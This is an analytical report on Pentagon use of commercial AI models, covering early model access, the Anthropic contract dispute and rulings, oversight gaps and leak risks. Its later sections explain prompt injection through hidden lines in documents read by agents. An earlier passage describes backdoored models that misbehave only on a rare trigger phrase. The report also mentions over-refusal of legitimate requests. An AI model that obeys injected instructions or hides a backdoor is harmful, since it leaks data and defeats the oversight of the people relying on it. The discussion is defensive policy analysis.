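A 2026 executive order gives federal officials a way to get some models before the public does. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) describes a voluntary framework in which the government identifies "covered frontier models" and their developers can give it access for up to 30 days before release. Hegseth's January strategy aimed to get new models to staff within 30 days after release, so the order could put some officials as much as two months ahead of their colleagues.

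According to Elbaum, the order's purpose is security, so the first users are likely to be specialists who look for dangerous abilities in models. A month would be enough for some testing, and perhaps for warning the owners of vulnerable systems, but rarely enough to install a model on a classified network. Because the scheme is voluntary, a company could presumably decline to take part.

Elbaum, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, wants to turn early access into a military advantage. The Department would station staff inside AI companies to watch for important advances. When they found one, the National Security Council could declare it a matter of "strategic overmatch", which would give the company legal cover to delay public release while the military built the model into its systems. The government would compensate the company for lost sales. Elbaum cites Project Glasswing,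 an Anthropic initiative, as a sign that companies will agree to staggered releases.

Elbaum accepts that foreign companies could start copying a model's abilities within days of its release. But new models appear every four to six months, so the United States would be starting on the next one by the time a rival finished its copy.

That schedule depends on the Department moving quickly. ChatGPT's seven-month wait to join the unclassified portal was longer than Elbaum's release cycle. At that speed, an exclusive window of a month or two would mostly pass while staff waited for approvals. Meanwhile, hospitals and banks would go without a model that might help them find their own security flaws. If the Department can install models as fast as it did Gemini 3.5 Flash in May, the plan becomes more convincing, but only for abilities that are much more useful for attack than for defence.

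### The cryptography findings

Anthropic and OpenAI have each used models that the public cannot yet buy to discover weaknesses in cryptographic methods that help keep the internet secure. On 5 December 2026 the companies announced that they were withholding the details from almost everyone. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics. They do not affect the newer standards that the US government has approved to resist quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public.

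The companies told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

The public learned of the findings in stages. On 2 December the NSA urged the owners of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer standards. Its advisory, quoted at length in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), mentioned "recent discoveries" by AI companies without naming them. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that he had been briefed, so at least one other company knew something before the public did, though he did not reveal how much. The joint statement names no algorithms, but Prince told people to assume that the warning covered anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography,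 two methods that secure much of the web.

Anthropic had been much more open in the summer. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on 28 July, describes two attacks that the company's researchers found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. The other works only on a reduced version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in operation. The December weaknesses are in cryptography that people rely on now, which is probably why the companies withheld the details.

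The usual argument for secrecy is that it gives defenders time, and it seems strong here. Cryptography takes years to replace, and even Anthropic and OpenAI do not expect to finish replacing it in their own systems until the first half of 2027. The NSA also warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read once they can. But the companies acknowledge that "American labs are not the only research labs". Two of them found weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third could, so secrecy may last for months rather than years.

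The findings could also be very useful to the government, because the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. If it knows about a weakness, it may be able to read other countries' messages until they change their systems. The companies did not disclose whether the government may use the findings this way, or how many officials have seen them.

Both companies are also strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models so that the models do not help people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The models will probably now refuse some legitimate cryptographers' questions, as they refused Hugging Face's. The statement does not specify whether the new safeguards cover ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, whose users could include military staff trying to carry out the NSA's advice.

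## Who sets the limits on use, and who checks them?

In principle, the Department now accepts only the law as a limit on its use of a supplier's AI. Anthropic wanted two further limits written into its contract, and the Department blacklisted the company for insisting on them. One court has since ruled the blacklisting unlawful, and another has upheld it under a different statute. Much less is known about how anyone checks what staff do with the models. GenAI.mil has been open for a year, and neither the Department's inspector general nor Congress's auditors appear to have published a review of it.

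### "Any lawful use"

In his January 2026 strategy, Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" into every Department contract for AI services. A supplier that signs gives up the right to forbid any use the law permits, even if its ordinary terms of service prohibit it.

Anthropic had already exempted defence customers from most of its ordinary terms. By January its defence policy allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The company kept two prohibitions, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a person making the decision.

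The Department argues that military decisions belong to officials who answer to voters, and that giving a supplier a say over lawful operations gives an unelected company a veto. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump, defends this position. It argues that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but that a "mission-critical" supplier that keeps control over lawful uses leaves commanders unsure what they can rely on.

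This worry was more serious while the Department depended on Claude for classified work. Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, told the court that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. Even if Anthropic always agreed, an officer under attack might not have time to call.

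The government's lawyers also cited a 2025 episode in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The episode is weak evidence about the version the military used, but it does show that a supplier's settings can interfere with legitimate work.

Anthropic defended its limits partly because it considered Claude too error-prone to run weapons without human control, and it knows the model's failures better than any customer does. It also argued that the law had not kept up with AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote to Michael that AI allows new kinds of surveillance of Americans, which lawmakers did not anticipate when they wrote the current rules. For example, government agencies have bought phone location records from commercial brokers. Reading millions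 of these records used to take more analysts than any agency had, but an agency can now legally use a language model to do it.

The legal limits on use can also change after a supplier signs a contract. Congress can amend a statute, and a president can replace an executive order. The main US rules on autonomous weapons are in a Department directive, which the Department can rewrite by itself. A company that accepts "any lawful use" therefore also accepts uses that become legal later.

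Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said in February that the Department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. If he was right, neither side wanted the uses they were fighting over, though they may have defined "mass surveillance" differently. An official could sincerely believe that analyzing purchased data is lawful and is not mass surveillance. The dispute was therefore largely about whether the Department's lawyers or the company's get to interpret the terms.

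Concern about depending on a supplier is a better reason to have several suppliers than to ban them from setting conditions. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he "had many other vendors to choose from". A department with three interchangeable models can drop one whose terms it dislikes, and would have no alternative only if every good supplier insisted on the same limits.

### How the negotiations failed

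The Department had seemed content with Anthropic's restrictions for some time. While they were in force, it gave the company a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. It began using Claude Gov, a version made for national security work, in March 2025, and in July it awarded Anthropic one of the four contracts worth up to $200 million each. The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil and the Department asked the company to remove all its usage limits.

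Amodei and Michael traded drafts for three months. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs, to take Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats treated Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

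Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Department six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute gave him that power.

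On 2 March Michael signed a memorandum that called Anthropic "hostile" and an unacceptable threat to national security. Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day. On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the latest draft contract.

### Two laws, two rulings

Hegseth had used two statutes with similar purposes, and each sent Anthropic's challenge to a different court.

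| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | 2018 |
| The risk it covers | That "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | That "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to deny or disrupt its function |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, in Washington |
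| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: exclusion upheld, 2–1 |

Judge Rita Lin, who heard the San Francisco case, temporarily blocked the government's measures in March (*Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*) and struck them down in August. She read Section 3252 as a law against covert acts, such as hiding malicious code, and held that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms.

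The government's account of the danger also changed during the case. In mid-March Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk in new versions. By the summer the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might "poison" a future model, though they accepted that its technology was no riskier than any other company's. The remaining claim was that the Department could not trust Anthropic. In her order, Judge Lin traced that claim mainly to the company's public criticism. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against protected speech and had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond before it acted.

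The procedure was also hasty. The Department's own rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Instead, Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, wrote the assessment one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. Lin did not order the Department to buy Claude, and she noted that it could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement rules.

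Anthropic asked the appeals court in Washington to suspend the other designation while the case went on. The judges refused in April, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against court control of military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, then ruled for the Department in September. The fullest news account is Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Katsas held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive, because its definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that he took "manipulate"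 to mean "skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and "deny" to mean "decline to grant or allow". On that reading, a supplier that trains its model to decline certain work is manipulating the model to deny a function.

Anthropic pointed out that it had no remote "kill switch". Katsas answered that the Department needs new versions, because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", and that Anthropic shapes how each one behaves. Defense News reported that he also took seriously the "deeply sobering prospect" of a constrained model shutting down and causing an operation to fail.

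Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded from the words around "manipulate" in the statute, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", that Congress meant deliberate subversion by deception. At the hearing in May she had said, "For the life of me, I don't see any evidence of maliciousness", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She objected that, under the majority's reading, any contractor able and willing to enforce a limit the Department finds unreasonable is automatically a security risk. Anthropic's replacement would then have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

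Her warning is hard to dismiss, because almost every software company decides what its next version will do, and the majority's definition does not protect a supplier that is open about its conditions. Katsas's best reply is that a military that depends on a product has to care whether it will work, and the supplier's good intentions do not help if it fails. That explains why the Department might stop buying Claude, but not fully why it also had to keep Claude out of other contractors' work. The government said that ordinary purchasing rules would not have dealt with Anthropic as a subcontractor, although Michael's memorandum had not raised that problem.

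The courts also disagreed about free speech, and the different wording of the two laws does not explain this disagreement. Katsas relied on the order of events, in a passage that Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes at length. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Department gave it a large contract and acted against it only after it rejected a contract term. Lin gave more weight to the officials' words, including Hegseth's attack on "sanctimonious rhetoric" and Michael's complaint about the company's behaviour in the press. Henderson did not decide the free speech question because she thought the statute settled the case.

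Hegseth may have used the designation as leverage, an explanation that fits the events at least as well. He warned in advance that he would impose it if Anthropic refused, and Michael was still trying to close the deal the day after Hegseth signed the designation. If so, neither fear of sabotage nor anger at Anthropic's opinions was the main reason for it.

Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so both rulings can stand and the label under the 2018 law remains. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's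 own statements point to a different kind of threat. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The case was still open in November, and the parties do not appear to have announced a settlement. The Department has meanwhile finished moving off Claude, so if Anthropic won, it would be eligible for the work again, but the ruling alone would not bring the work back.

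### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI has published parts of its contract for classified networks, with an explanation. The contract lets the US Department of War use the models "for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law, operational requirements" and established safety and oversight protocols. But OpenAI's three red lines, listed in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War*, rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

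The first two are close to the limits that Anthropic lost its contract over. OpenAI reconciles them with "all lawful purposes" by arguing that current law, the contract's wording and its own technical controls already exclude those uses. It also says that a later, looser rule would not widen what the Department may do, because the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today". The blogger drew337494 reproduces this argument in *Perfectly Transparent* but is unsure how strong it is.

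If the clause works as OpenAI describes, the company won a valuable concession, because the clause would bind future administrations to the rules of early 2026. The Department would also have accepted a limit beyond the law in force at the time of use, which is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's position. OpenAI has published only extracts, and a court might read the full contract differently.

Critics found the first version vague. The Intercept (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced additions a few days later that were meant to rule out domestic spying. He also said the Department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services under the deal. OpenAI has told the government that it opposes Anthropic's designation.

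The companies' means of enforcement differ more than their limits do. Anthropic relied only on its contract. OpenAI runs its own safety software around the model and updates its classifiers, which are smaller programs that scan requests and answers for forbidden uses. OpenAI can therefore interfere with a military user more directly than Anthropic could, although it was Anthropic that the Department accused of wanting a veto. Trump's June memorandum may reduce OpenAI's power, since it requires suppliers to get approval before they "materially modify" a model the military depends on. It is unclear whether a stricter classifier counts as a material change.

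Google and xAI do not appear to have published comparable terms. Vincent reported that the Department sought unrestricted lawful use for every generative AI product it bought. Both companies' contracts therefore probably contain the clause, and they may also contain limits that neither company has disclosed.

### How a supplier could detect a breach

A supplier normally enforces its terms by monitoring how customers use its product, but on a military network it may see nothing. Anthropic could not read the Department's requests to Claude Gov. A program on that system gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores, and the program could not block anything. If an analyst had used Claude to search Americans' messages, the company would have had no technical means of finding out.

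OpenAI's arrangement goes further, because its classifiers can run inside the secure network, next to the model, and employees with clearances could review what the software flags. This should work fairly well for requests that are suspicious in themselves, such as an instruction to select and strike targets without human approval. It would work less well for surveillance, because a request to summarise one person's travel records looks the same whether the analyst has a court order or is working through a list of a million names. A classifier would need to detect patterns across many users, and someone would still have to know the legal authority behind each request.

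Autonomous weapons raise a similar difficulty. The model might receive an image from another program and return a description, but the classifier has no access to the software and procedures that determine whether a person then makes the decision to fire. OpenAI relies partly on its cloud-only rule to address this, reasoning that a drone can't easily use a model that isn't on board. A drone with a good data link could still call a model in the cloud, although the delay and the risk of jamming make that unattractive in combat.

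Suppliers can also learn about a use from other companies or the press. According to Michael, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's role after the January operation to capture Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic gave the court media reports that identify the contractor as Palantir. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Department that the company did not object to the use.

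Michael then cited the question as a reason to distrust Anthropic, writing that it "raised material doubts" about whether the company would make its software stop working. Other suppliers will have noticed, and a company that hears a rumour of a breach now has a good commercial reason not to ask about it.

A supplier that did confirm a breach would have few good options. An employee with a clearance could not lawfully publish the details but could report them inside the company or to an inspector general. The company could end the contract or hold back its next model, but Katsas was worried about a supplier's power to hold back updates.

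### The rules for an ordinary user

A supplier's contract binds the Department, so an airman who never signed it cannot breach it. He must still follow the law, orders and local policy. Classification and privacy law apply on GenAI.mil as they do elsewhere. The portal's authorisation limits him to controlled unclassified information, and his service may be stricter, as the Navy is with personal data. Breaking a lawful military regulation can lead to a court-martial. A civilian employee would more likely face discipline or lose access, and a contractor could lose the job.

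It is less clear what he may ask the model to do. Officials have said they do not want GenAI.mil used for combat, but they do not appear to have published a Department-wide list of forbidden tasks. Michael's claim that the policies are clear may be true of documents that only staff can read.

Hegseth told everyone to "learn" the portal, but he does not seem to have required them to take a course before logging in. Few of its users had signed up for training by June. Most of the rest have presumably had the general security training that comes with a government account. That would teach them not to paste in secrets, but not necessarily that a model can invent a regulation or that combining unclassified facts can produce a classified one.

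A short compulsory lesson at first login would be cheap, and the Department could test whether it reduced mistakes. But staff already complain about compulsory training and often click through it, so a reminder that appears when someone uploads a file might do more good.

Agents make responsibility harder to assign. Suppose a supply sergeant builds an agent that sorts requests for spare parts and shares it with another unit. The agent puts an urgent request for helicopter parts in the wrong queue there, and a medical flight cannot take off. The clerk in the second unit trusted the queue, and the sergeant never promised that the agent would work there. CDAO runs the platform, Google supplied the tool, and a commander let staff rely on it.

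By military custom, commanders are responsible for everything their units do. This works well enough when a commander knows that an agent exists, but with so many agents on the portal, many commanders probably do not. The Department does not appear to have published a rule on who must approve a shared agent, who maintains it when its builder changes jobs, or how long its records are kept. Requiring a named owner for every shared agent would solve much of this. An investigator could also use the portal's login records to trace who built each agent.

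Payments are one area with firmer rules. Federal law can make an official who certifies an improper payment personally liable for it, and a model's mistake is unlikely to be much of an excuse. These officials therefore have a much stronger incentive to check an agent's work than a planner whose name appears on no single decision.

### The Department's own tests

The lawsuit revealed details of testing that the Department had not publicised. Before approving each new Claude model for national security systems, the Department and outside cloud providers tested its security and evaluated it independently. Evaluators gave the model prompts that imitated real tasks and compared its behaviour with earlier results and with people's answers. Anthropic did not supervise the work. This account comes from Thiyagu Ramasamy, head of Anthropic's public-sector business, but the government's lawyers also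 relied on it.

So the Department tests behaviour on at least some systems, as well as checking servers and access controls. It has published no scores or pass marks. Ramasamy's account is about Claude on national security systems, so it isn't evidence that Gemini, ChatGPT or Grok went through the same process for GenAI.mil. Hegseth's drive to remove "blockers" also covers testing, and could shorten tests as well as reduce duplication.

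Tests like these should catch a model that often gives wrong answers or refuses ordinary work. They are less likely to catch the poisoning that the government's lawyers described. A malicious supplier could train a model to misbehave only when given a rare phrase, and evaluators who never typed the phrase would see nothing wrong. But any supplier could do this, as the government had in effect accepted, so the danger is a reason to test every supplier's models more deeply.

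Trump's June memorandum called for a national test range for AI in national security, as part of a roadmap due by 3 September. A range could run the same realistic tasks on every supplier's model, connected to the Department's own tools and data, and repeat them whenever a model changed. It would be a good place to test which models pick unlawful targets in a simulated crisis or leak one user's files to another.

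No public version of the roadmap appears to exist, though officials may have finished it on time and kept it classified. Outsiders therefore cannot tell who would run the range, whether suppliers would see the results, or whether a model that failed would stay off the networks.

### Inspectors, auditors and Congress

The Department's inspector general can examine its records and interview its staff, including on classified programmes. The Government Accountability Office does similar work for Congress. Neither appears to have published findings on GenAI.mil or on language models in classified systems by early December 2026. Audits often take a year or more, so one may be under way. A first audit could usefully check how often staff put forbidden data into the portal and whether anyone reads the logs. It could also count the errors in a sample of finished documents.

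Congress has had at least one formal opportunity to look more closely. Before using Section 3252, the secretary must tell the relevant committees which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical letters without that discussion, and according to Judge Lin's order, Congress did not ask for more. Committee members may have asked questions in private, but Congress did not visibly object when the written safeguard it had designed failed.

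So far the most informative outside check has been a lawsuit. People learned who wrote the risk assessment because the government filed its record on the public docket. A declaration from Anthropic described how Claude Gov scored requests and how the Department tested it. But litigation is an unreliable form of oversight. This case arose because the Department threatened a rich company with billions of dollars in losses, and the judges examined how the Department treated that company. They had no reason to examine what 1.7 million people were typing into GenAI.mil.

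Congress could also settle much of the original argument by statute. If it defined and prohibited mass surveillance by AI, or required human control over certain weapons, "any lawful use" would exclude uses that violated those rules under every supplier's contract, including Google's and xAI's. A later defence secretary could not remove these limits by rewriting a directive.

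## How could sensitive information get out?

Most known cases start with someone putting a document into the wrong program. The best-documented case involved unclassified contracting papers at a civilian agency. No confirmed leak of classified information through GenAI.mil appears to be public, although the Department might well not disclose one. Evidence for less ordinary paths, such as a hijacked agent or a model that misuses its own access, comes mostly from laboratory tests and reasoning about how the software works.

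### Material in the wrong place

GenAI.mil is not allowed to hold anything more sensitive than controlled unclassified information (CUI), so a user who pastes in a secret report has spilled classified information, even though the portal belongs to the government. The law firm Tully Legal warns service members in *Generative AI at the DoW* that even paraphrasing classified tactics may count as unauthorised disclosure.

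Users are probably most likely to spill information from a secret network by paraphrasing it. SIPRNet has no open connection to the portal, so they have to carry a file across or retype it. Software can search an uploaded file for classification markings, but a sentence typed from memory has no markings.

The closest thing to a documented case inside the Department concerns bomb disposal. Early in 2026 the military's technology centre for explosive ordnance disposal (EOD) warned technicians not to upload restricted material from their reference library to generative AI, including tools the Pentagon had approved. The library explains how to take apart American and foreign weapons and contains CUI and classified manuals. DefenseScoop's *Military warns EOD techs against uploading ‘highly sensitive’ bomb disposal data* cites internal correspondence suggesting that users "may be attempting" such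 uploads. A Navy spokesperson confirmed the warning but said there were no known incidents. These accounts could both be true if technicians tried and failed, or if nobody has checked.

The spokesperson said the centre was worried about leaks to adversaries and the spread of information that could help people make or use explosive weapons. Brian Castner, a former EOD officer, told DefenseScoop that other countries would also like to know which of their weapons American technicians can disarm. The warning covers approved tools presumably because only bomb technicians may use the library, whatever a manual's classification level. A technician who attached a manual to an agent and shared the agent with another unit would break that restriction even if the file never left a government server.

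Text entered into a public chatbot leaves the government's systems. In the summer of 2025 Madhu Gottumukkala, the acting director of the cyber agency CISA, uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT, according to a Politico report summarised in TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT*. The documents were unclassified but marked "for official use only". The uploads set off security alerts, and the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent, reviewed whether they had exposed government information.

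CISA replied that Gottumukkala had last used ChatGPT in mid-July 2025, under a temporary exception given to some employees. That conflicts with the timeline other officials gave, according to IBTimes UK's *Cyber Chief Madhu Gottumukkala Caught in ChatGPT Scandal*. In a letter to the agency, Grassley (2026), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked for the documents and the findings of the review. He also asked whether anyone had tried to get OpenAI to delete its copies of the files, which only the company can do.

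CISA normally blocks ChatGPT on its systems, and the alerts suggest its monitoring worked. But an employee who retyped the same papers on a home computer would not have triggered any alerts. The official who told Vincent about paying for Claude at home did not admit to putting government information into it, but did describe how tempting a much faster tool was.

When GenAI.mil opened, sources told DefenseScoop that personnel had already been using commercial models for tasks such as awards packages, performance reviews and writing orders. One official worried that this had spilled data to the companies. These accounts are anonymous and do not describe a particular leak, but they are a good argument for wide access, because fewer people need a private tool if the Department offers a decent one approved for controlled unclassified information (CUI). That argument weakens when the official tool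 falls behind what people have on their phones.

Staff also chose convenience over approved systems before they had chatbots. In March 2025 the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked the Department's inspector general to review press reports that Defence Secretary Hegseth had used Signal, a private messaging app, for official business. The inspector general published two reports that December. One covered the facts of the case, and the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports* (2025) covered the wider problem of messaging systems outside the Department's control. Since even the defence secretary's messaging prompted a review, a rule against private chatbots is unlikely to stop all staff from using them.

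People can be careless with sensitive information even when they have no deadline or grievance. Players of War Thunder, an online combat game with detailed models of real tanks and aircraft, have repeatedly posted restricted material on its forums to win arguments about weapons. In *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (Foreign Policy In Focus, 2026), Michael Cody, who writes on defence policy, uses these leaks to argue that some users will become too comfortable with GenAI.mil. He also cites research in which people disclosed more to conversational software than to humans or questionnaires.

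The comparison supports Cody's point about carelessness. However, everyone on a forum can see a leaked post, including foreign intelligence officers and the moderators who take it down, whereas only the provider and perhaps a few administrators can see what somebody pastes into a chatbot. A chatbot leak will therefore do less immediate harm, but it may go unnoticed for years. The research on disclosure is about how freely people talk, and only a separate study could show whether soldiers are freer with military information too.

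Tyler Saltsman, the founder of EdgeRunner AI, told DefenseScoop that people naturally paste in too much context, including planning details and internal emails, to get a better answer. His company sells a competing product, but his claim is plausible because most advice on using chatbots tells people to give more context. Training could teach users what to leave out. In December 2026, a year after the portal opened, the Department was still creating some required, "very basic" AI training, according to *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel* (Graham, 2026).

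### Harmless records that add up

A user can also reveal a secret without pasting one in, because the compilation rule applies to whatever a model puts together.

Suppose a clerk at an American air base has to write a one-page summary of next month's administrative business. He uploads three batches of paperwork to GenAI.mil, none of it above CUI. The leave records show that one transport squadron has cancelled leave for 140 of its 180 people from 4 March, while the other squadrons' leave is unchanged. The fuel orders include deliveries to a small airfield on a Pacific island from 6 March, with enough fuel for about ten flights a day. The travel forms show 12 communications and security specialists flying to the same island on 25 February, with no return date.

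A capable model will probably connect the details in the forms, because a summary that makes connections is more useful than a list. It might write that most of the squadron will move to the island around 6 March, after an advance party, and fly about ten times a day. If the deployment is secret, the clerk now has its place, date and approximate size on a system that isn't approved for secrets, even though none of the forms stated any of this as a plan.

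The clerk may not have the clearance to know that a deployment is planned, so he can't tell that the summary reveals it. An operations officer would notice at once but may never see the summary. The text stays in the chat history, and the clerk may email it to everyone who attends the commander's weekly meeting.

Anyone with the same papers could always have worked this out, and foreign analysts are trained to do so. But it used to take hours of reading and some curiosity, and few clerks had a reason to try. The model does it in seconds, even when the user only wanted a summary.

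The guess could also be wrong, since the same paperwork would fit an exercise or hurricane relief. A wrong guess gives away no secret, though it might start a rumour. Access is a stronger limit, because the clerk needed all three batches and had to find and upload them himself, as the portal has had few links to internal files. If the Department connects the portal to personnel, fuel and travel systems, as users would like, a single question could retrieve all three batches. The Department could measure the risk fairly cheaply by giving a model the routine paperwork from before a past operation and checking how often its summary reveals the operation.

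The questions people ask can add up in the same way. In *An Emerging Risk*, Johnson, an Army strategist who teaches at the National Defense University, imagines an officer asking for an essay on how China would respond to a joint resupply of a disputed shoal in the South China Sea. One such prompt reveals little, but thousands of them, with the follow-up questions, would show what American planners worry about and how they reason. He welcomes the protected portal but argues that it also collects these prompts in one place.

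Johnson gives no example of a foreign service doing this, and it would first have to steal the prompts. Most of them would be about routine matters such as job descriptions and spare parts, but another language model could easily pick out the interesting ones, even among tens of millions. Unclassified systems do get hacked. In November 2026, the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence confirmed that hackers had breached an unclassified system they use for open-source intelligence (intelligence drawn from public material), according to Starks (2026), in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*. Deleting old conversations after a few months would leave less to steal, but the Department does not appear to have published how long it keeps them.

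Software might eventually also help with compilation. On 5 October the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered a trial of an Air Force system that uses AI to help classify information. Hundreds of officials now make the original decisions on what is secret, often with outdated tools, and the Department has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. The memorandum calls the eventual system "the single, digital authoritative reference" for those decisions (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*).

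A program that can recognize classified information could in principle check the clerk's summary and warn him before he sends it. The memorandum does not appear to promise such a program, which would itself contain a guide to the Department's secrets. Josh Wallin of CNAS told Lawrence that automation could reduce both over- and under-classification. He also warned that it could misclassify information faster, and that quicker declassification gives adversaries more pieces of information to combine.

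### Instructions hidden in documents

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. It usually tells them apart from context, but it can mistake one for the other. If an invoice includes a line telling the reader to attach last month's contracts to the reply, a model might do it, though a human clerk would find the request odd. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The attacker only needs to get the model to read a document, which may not require breaking into anything, and can hide the line in white text or in a part of the file that people never open.

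A simple chatbot can do limited damage because it can only put words on the user's screen. An agent is more exposed. Suppose a contracting office builds one that reads bids from outside companies, compares them with internal cost estimates and drafts replies. A dishonest bidder could use the agent to steal those estimates because it reads text from outsiders, has access to files they want and has a way to send information back. Removing any one of these three conditions would prevent this theft, but the agent could still give the office a false summary of the bid, which might help the bidder just as much.

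No case of a hidden instruction leaking information from GenAI.mil appears to be public. The portal's agents have had little access to email or internal files, which protects it to some extent. Users miss that access more than any other feature, but an attacker would need it for a hidden instruction to work.

By April 2026 users had built 100,000 agents, and many of them were presumably not programmers. An attacker can send the same document widely without knowing which agents are badly set up. If it reached 1,000 agents and the defences stopped it 99 times out of 100, ten agents would follow the instructions in it. Because all those agents run on a few models, wording that gets past a model in one office will often get past it in another, so the failures would tend to cluster.

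Shared agents make this worse. An agent may be safe while it reads only one unit's maintenance logs, then become unsafe when someone in another unit gives it supplier emails. This can happen without carelessness by either that person or the agent's builder, who may have changed jobs by then.

The attacker may also already be inside the system. Mieke Eoyang, a former deputy assistant defence secretary for cyber policy, writes in Defense One's *Military AI needs guardrails* that Chinese hackers have used credentials stolen from legitimate users to move around American systems. She warns that they could target the Department's AI systems, or the companies that train them, to alter what the models produce. An intruder using a legitimate account could leave a poisoned document in a shared folder, where it would look like any other internal file.

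Better training makes models less likely to obey instructions hidden in the text they read, but nobody has reduced the rate to zero. Restricting permissions is more dependable. An agent that reads outside mail should not also be able to open sensitive files, and a person should approve anything it sends outside the organization. Approval only works if that person reads each message, and someone who approves 200 replies a day will soon stop doing so.

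On SIPRNet and JWICS, stolen text has no open route to the internet. But a document that someone transfers from a lower-classification network could contain a hidden instruction that leads an AI agent to copy material from a restricted folder into an ordinary one. The material would stay on the network but become available to people with no need to know it.

### Training on classified data

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Department was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Models on classified networks could already read secret documents to answer questions, but they did not learn from them. The report relied on one defence official. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* and OODA Loop's *The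 Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* all repeat it, so they do not independently confirm it.

The official described a plan, and the Department does not appear to have announced since then that it has approved or started such training. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it had. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. Many are heavily redacted, and only one of the contracts, OpenAI's, covers work on classified networks. The other companies' terms on training may be in documents the government has not yet released.

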